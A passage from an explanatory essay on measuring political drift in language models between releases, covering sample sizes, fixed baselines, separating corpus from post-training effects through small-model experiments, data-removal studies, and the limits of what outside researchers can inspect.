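This assumes perfect measurement, and real scores contain chance variation. For a share near 50%, the number of independent answers needed from each of the two models is roughly

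n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / d² = 3.92 / d²

where d is the size of the shift as a fraction. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size (its statistical power).

| Shift to detect | Answers needed per release |
|---|---|
| 1.5 points | about 17,400 |
| 4.5 points | about 1,940 |
| 15 points | about 175 |

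Detecting a shift one-third as large takes nine times as many answers. A fixed baseline therefore also saves work, because the developer can wait until small shifts add up to one that is easier to measure.

With 1,940 answers per release, the 3-point alarm would go off at the third release about 82% of the time. But if nothing had changed, each comparison would still set it off about 6% of the time, and the chance of at least one false alarm over ten releases would be about one in three. This is partly because every comparison uses the same baseline, so a sampling error in the baseline affects them all. The developer can measure the baseline with many more answers, which only has to be done once, and repeat the test after any alarm.

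These calculations depend on the answers being independent, but asking a model the same question a hundred times may produce a hundred nearly identical answers. Cen and colleagues warn that their daily answers were highly correlated and sometimes identical, so treating each as new evidence would have made their results look too precise. Repeating a question helps measure the model's answer to it accurately, but a claim about the model's politics in general requires many different questions.

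Asking both releases the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed to detect a shift. If each release answers every question once and 10% of the answers differ between them, about 3,500 questions are enough to detect a shift of 1.5 percentage points. The reduction is smaller when more answers differ.

A larger difficulty is that scores move a lot between releases for ordinary reasons. *The Moving Target* (2026) followed four lines of open chat models and found that the change from one release to the next had a standard deviation of about 7 points on a safety benchmark, 12 on truthfulness and 13 on fairness. Even with a standard deviation of 7.5 points and no steady drift, a 3-point alarm would go off at about seven releases in ten. If each change built on the last, ten of them would typically add up to about 24 points in either direction, more than the 15 points of drift in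 the example.

Scores on political questions may be steadier than these benchmarks. If they aren't, the alarm can show that a model has changed but not that many small influences changed it, so the developer has to find the cause another way.

### Separating the corpus from deliberate changes

Between two releases, a developer usually changes the corpus and the post-training together. Small models can separate the effects. The developer trains one on the old corpus and one on the new, then puts copies of each through both the old and the new post-training. These invented scores show what might come out:

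| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old corpus | 50 | 46 |
| New corpus | 54 | 51 |

The finished model's score rose from 50 to 51, too little to set off any alarm, but the new corpus had raised it by 4 or 5 points and the new post-training had lowered it by 3 or 4. If the developer later relaxed the post-training, the shift from the corpus would reappear.

If the corpus turns out to be responsible, the next step is to remove one source at a time and retrain. Everything else should stay the same, including the amount of training, so the developer has to replace the removed text. Replacing articles about a war with recipes removes both the topic and the slant, while replacing them with other articles about the war removes mainly the slant. A careful test would include both replacements to help separate the effect of the slant from that of the topic.

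Removing text from training data can have surprisingly small effects. *Under the Influence* removed every sentence it could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one. The accuracy of the model trained on Wikipedia fell from 20.5% to 17.3%, and it lost 261 facts, out of more than 3,200 in the test. The filter probably missed some sentences, and the model could guess some answers from indirect evidence. Removing text about Warsaw also helped one model name the capital of the Czech Republic, because Warsaw no longer competed with Prague as an answer. A developer who removed one country's state media might likewise change a model's answers about neighbouring countries.

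Retraining the model for every source would be expensive. For sources on unrelated subjects, Bordt and Pawelczyk's method of combining experiments in one training run would reduce the cost. Resuming training from a partly trained model, as they also did, is even cheaper. But they found signs that text used late in training affects the final model more, so a test that adds a source at the end may exaggerate the effect of text that would normally be spread throughout the run.

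Small models can also understate a source's influence. If the source makes up less than a critical share of the corpus, a small model may learn nothing from it even though a larger one would learn a great deal, so finding no effect in a small model doesn't rule out an effect in a larger one. In *Under the Influence*, the effect of removing data also changed with scale. The researchers removed sentences containing words such as "any" and "ever" in negative contexts, then tested whether the model still used them correctly. Accuracy fell by 16 points in a model trained on 68 million tokens and by 32 points in a larger one trained on 5.6 billion. When they removed sentences with words such as "himself", the smallest model became slightly better at using them, the opposite of the expected effect. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the variation may be chance.

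A developer can train models of several sizes and check whether a source's effect grows with model size. It also helps to remove all the pages that carry the same message as a group, whoever published them, because several sources may each seem harmless but cross a threshold together. If even the largest test model shows no effect, the developer can say only that the source has little influence on models up to that size.

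Once a test has identified the source that caused the shift, the developer can reduce its weight in the next corpus. To correct a model already in use, the developer can train it further on balanced supervised examples. These are a better choice than balanced preference pairs, which tend to leave an existing lean in place.

### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can do most of this for Olmo 3, the only one of the three model families Ceron and colleagues studied that had open data from every stage. They can test the answers of the leading commercial models but can't inspect the training data, so they can't know how much came from each source, what text the filters removed or how much weight each language had.

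Crawler settings give only a partial view of what goes into training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that *Le Monde*, the *Wall Street Journal* and several other newspapers block most AI crawlers but allow OpenAI's under licensing deals. Two companies that start from the same public web can therefore have different news in their training data, and outsiders can't tell how much weight either company gives it.

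Laboratories publish related work, including OpenAI's March 2026 test of documents about AI behaviour. Anthropic has run a pilot that gave outside researchers aggregate data on how people use Claude. That data could help them choose realistic questions for a drift test, but it doesn't show what Claude was trained on. Developers may also run long-term comparisons privately. Ceron and colleagues want policymakers to require more detailed documentation of pretraining data, including the reasons for particular choices.

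Changes to the models can be just as hard to see. Some of the jumps that Cen and colleagues recorded matched no announced update, and *Do LLMs Have Values?* found that alignment training redirects a model's values from one generation to the next. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a change in score came from the corpus, the post-training or a hidden instruction to the chatbot. Companies also retire old models, so an outside group that wants a fixed baseline has to collect plenty of answers while the model is still available.
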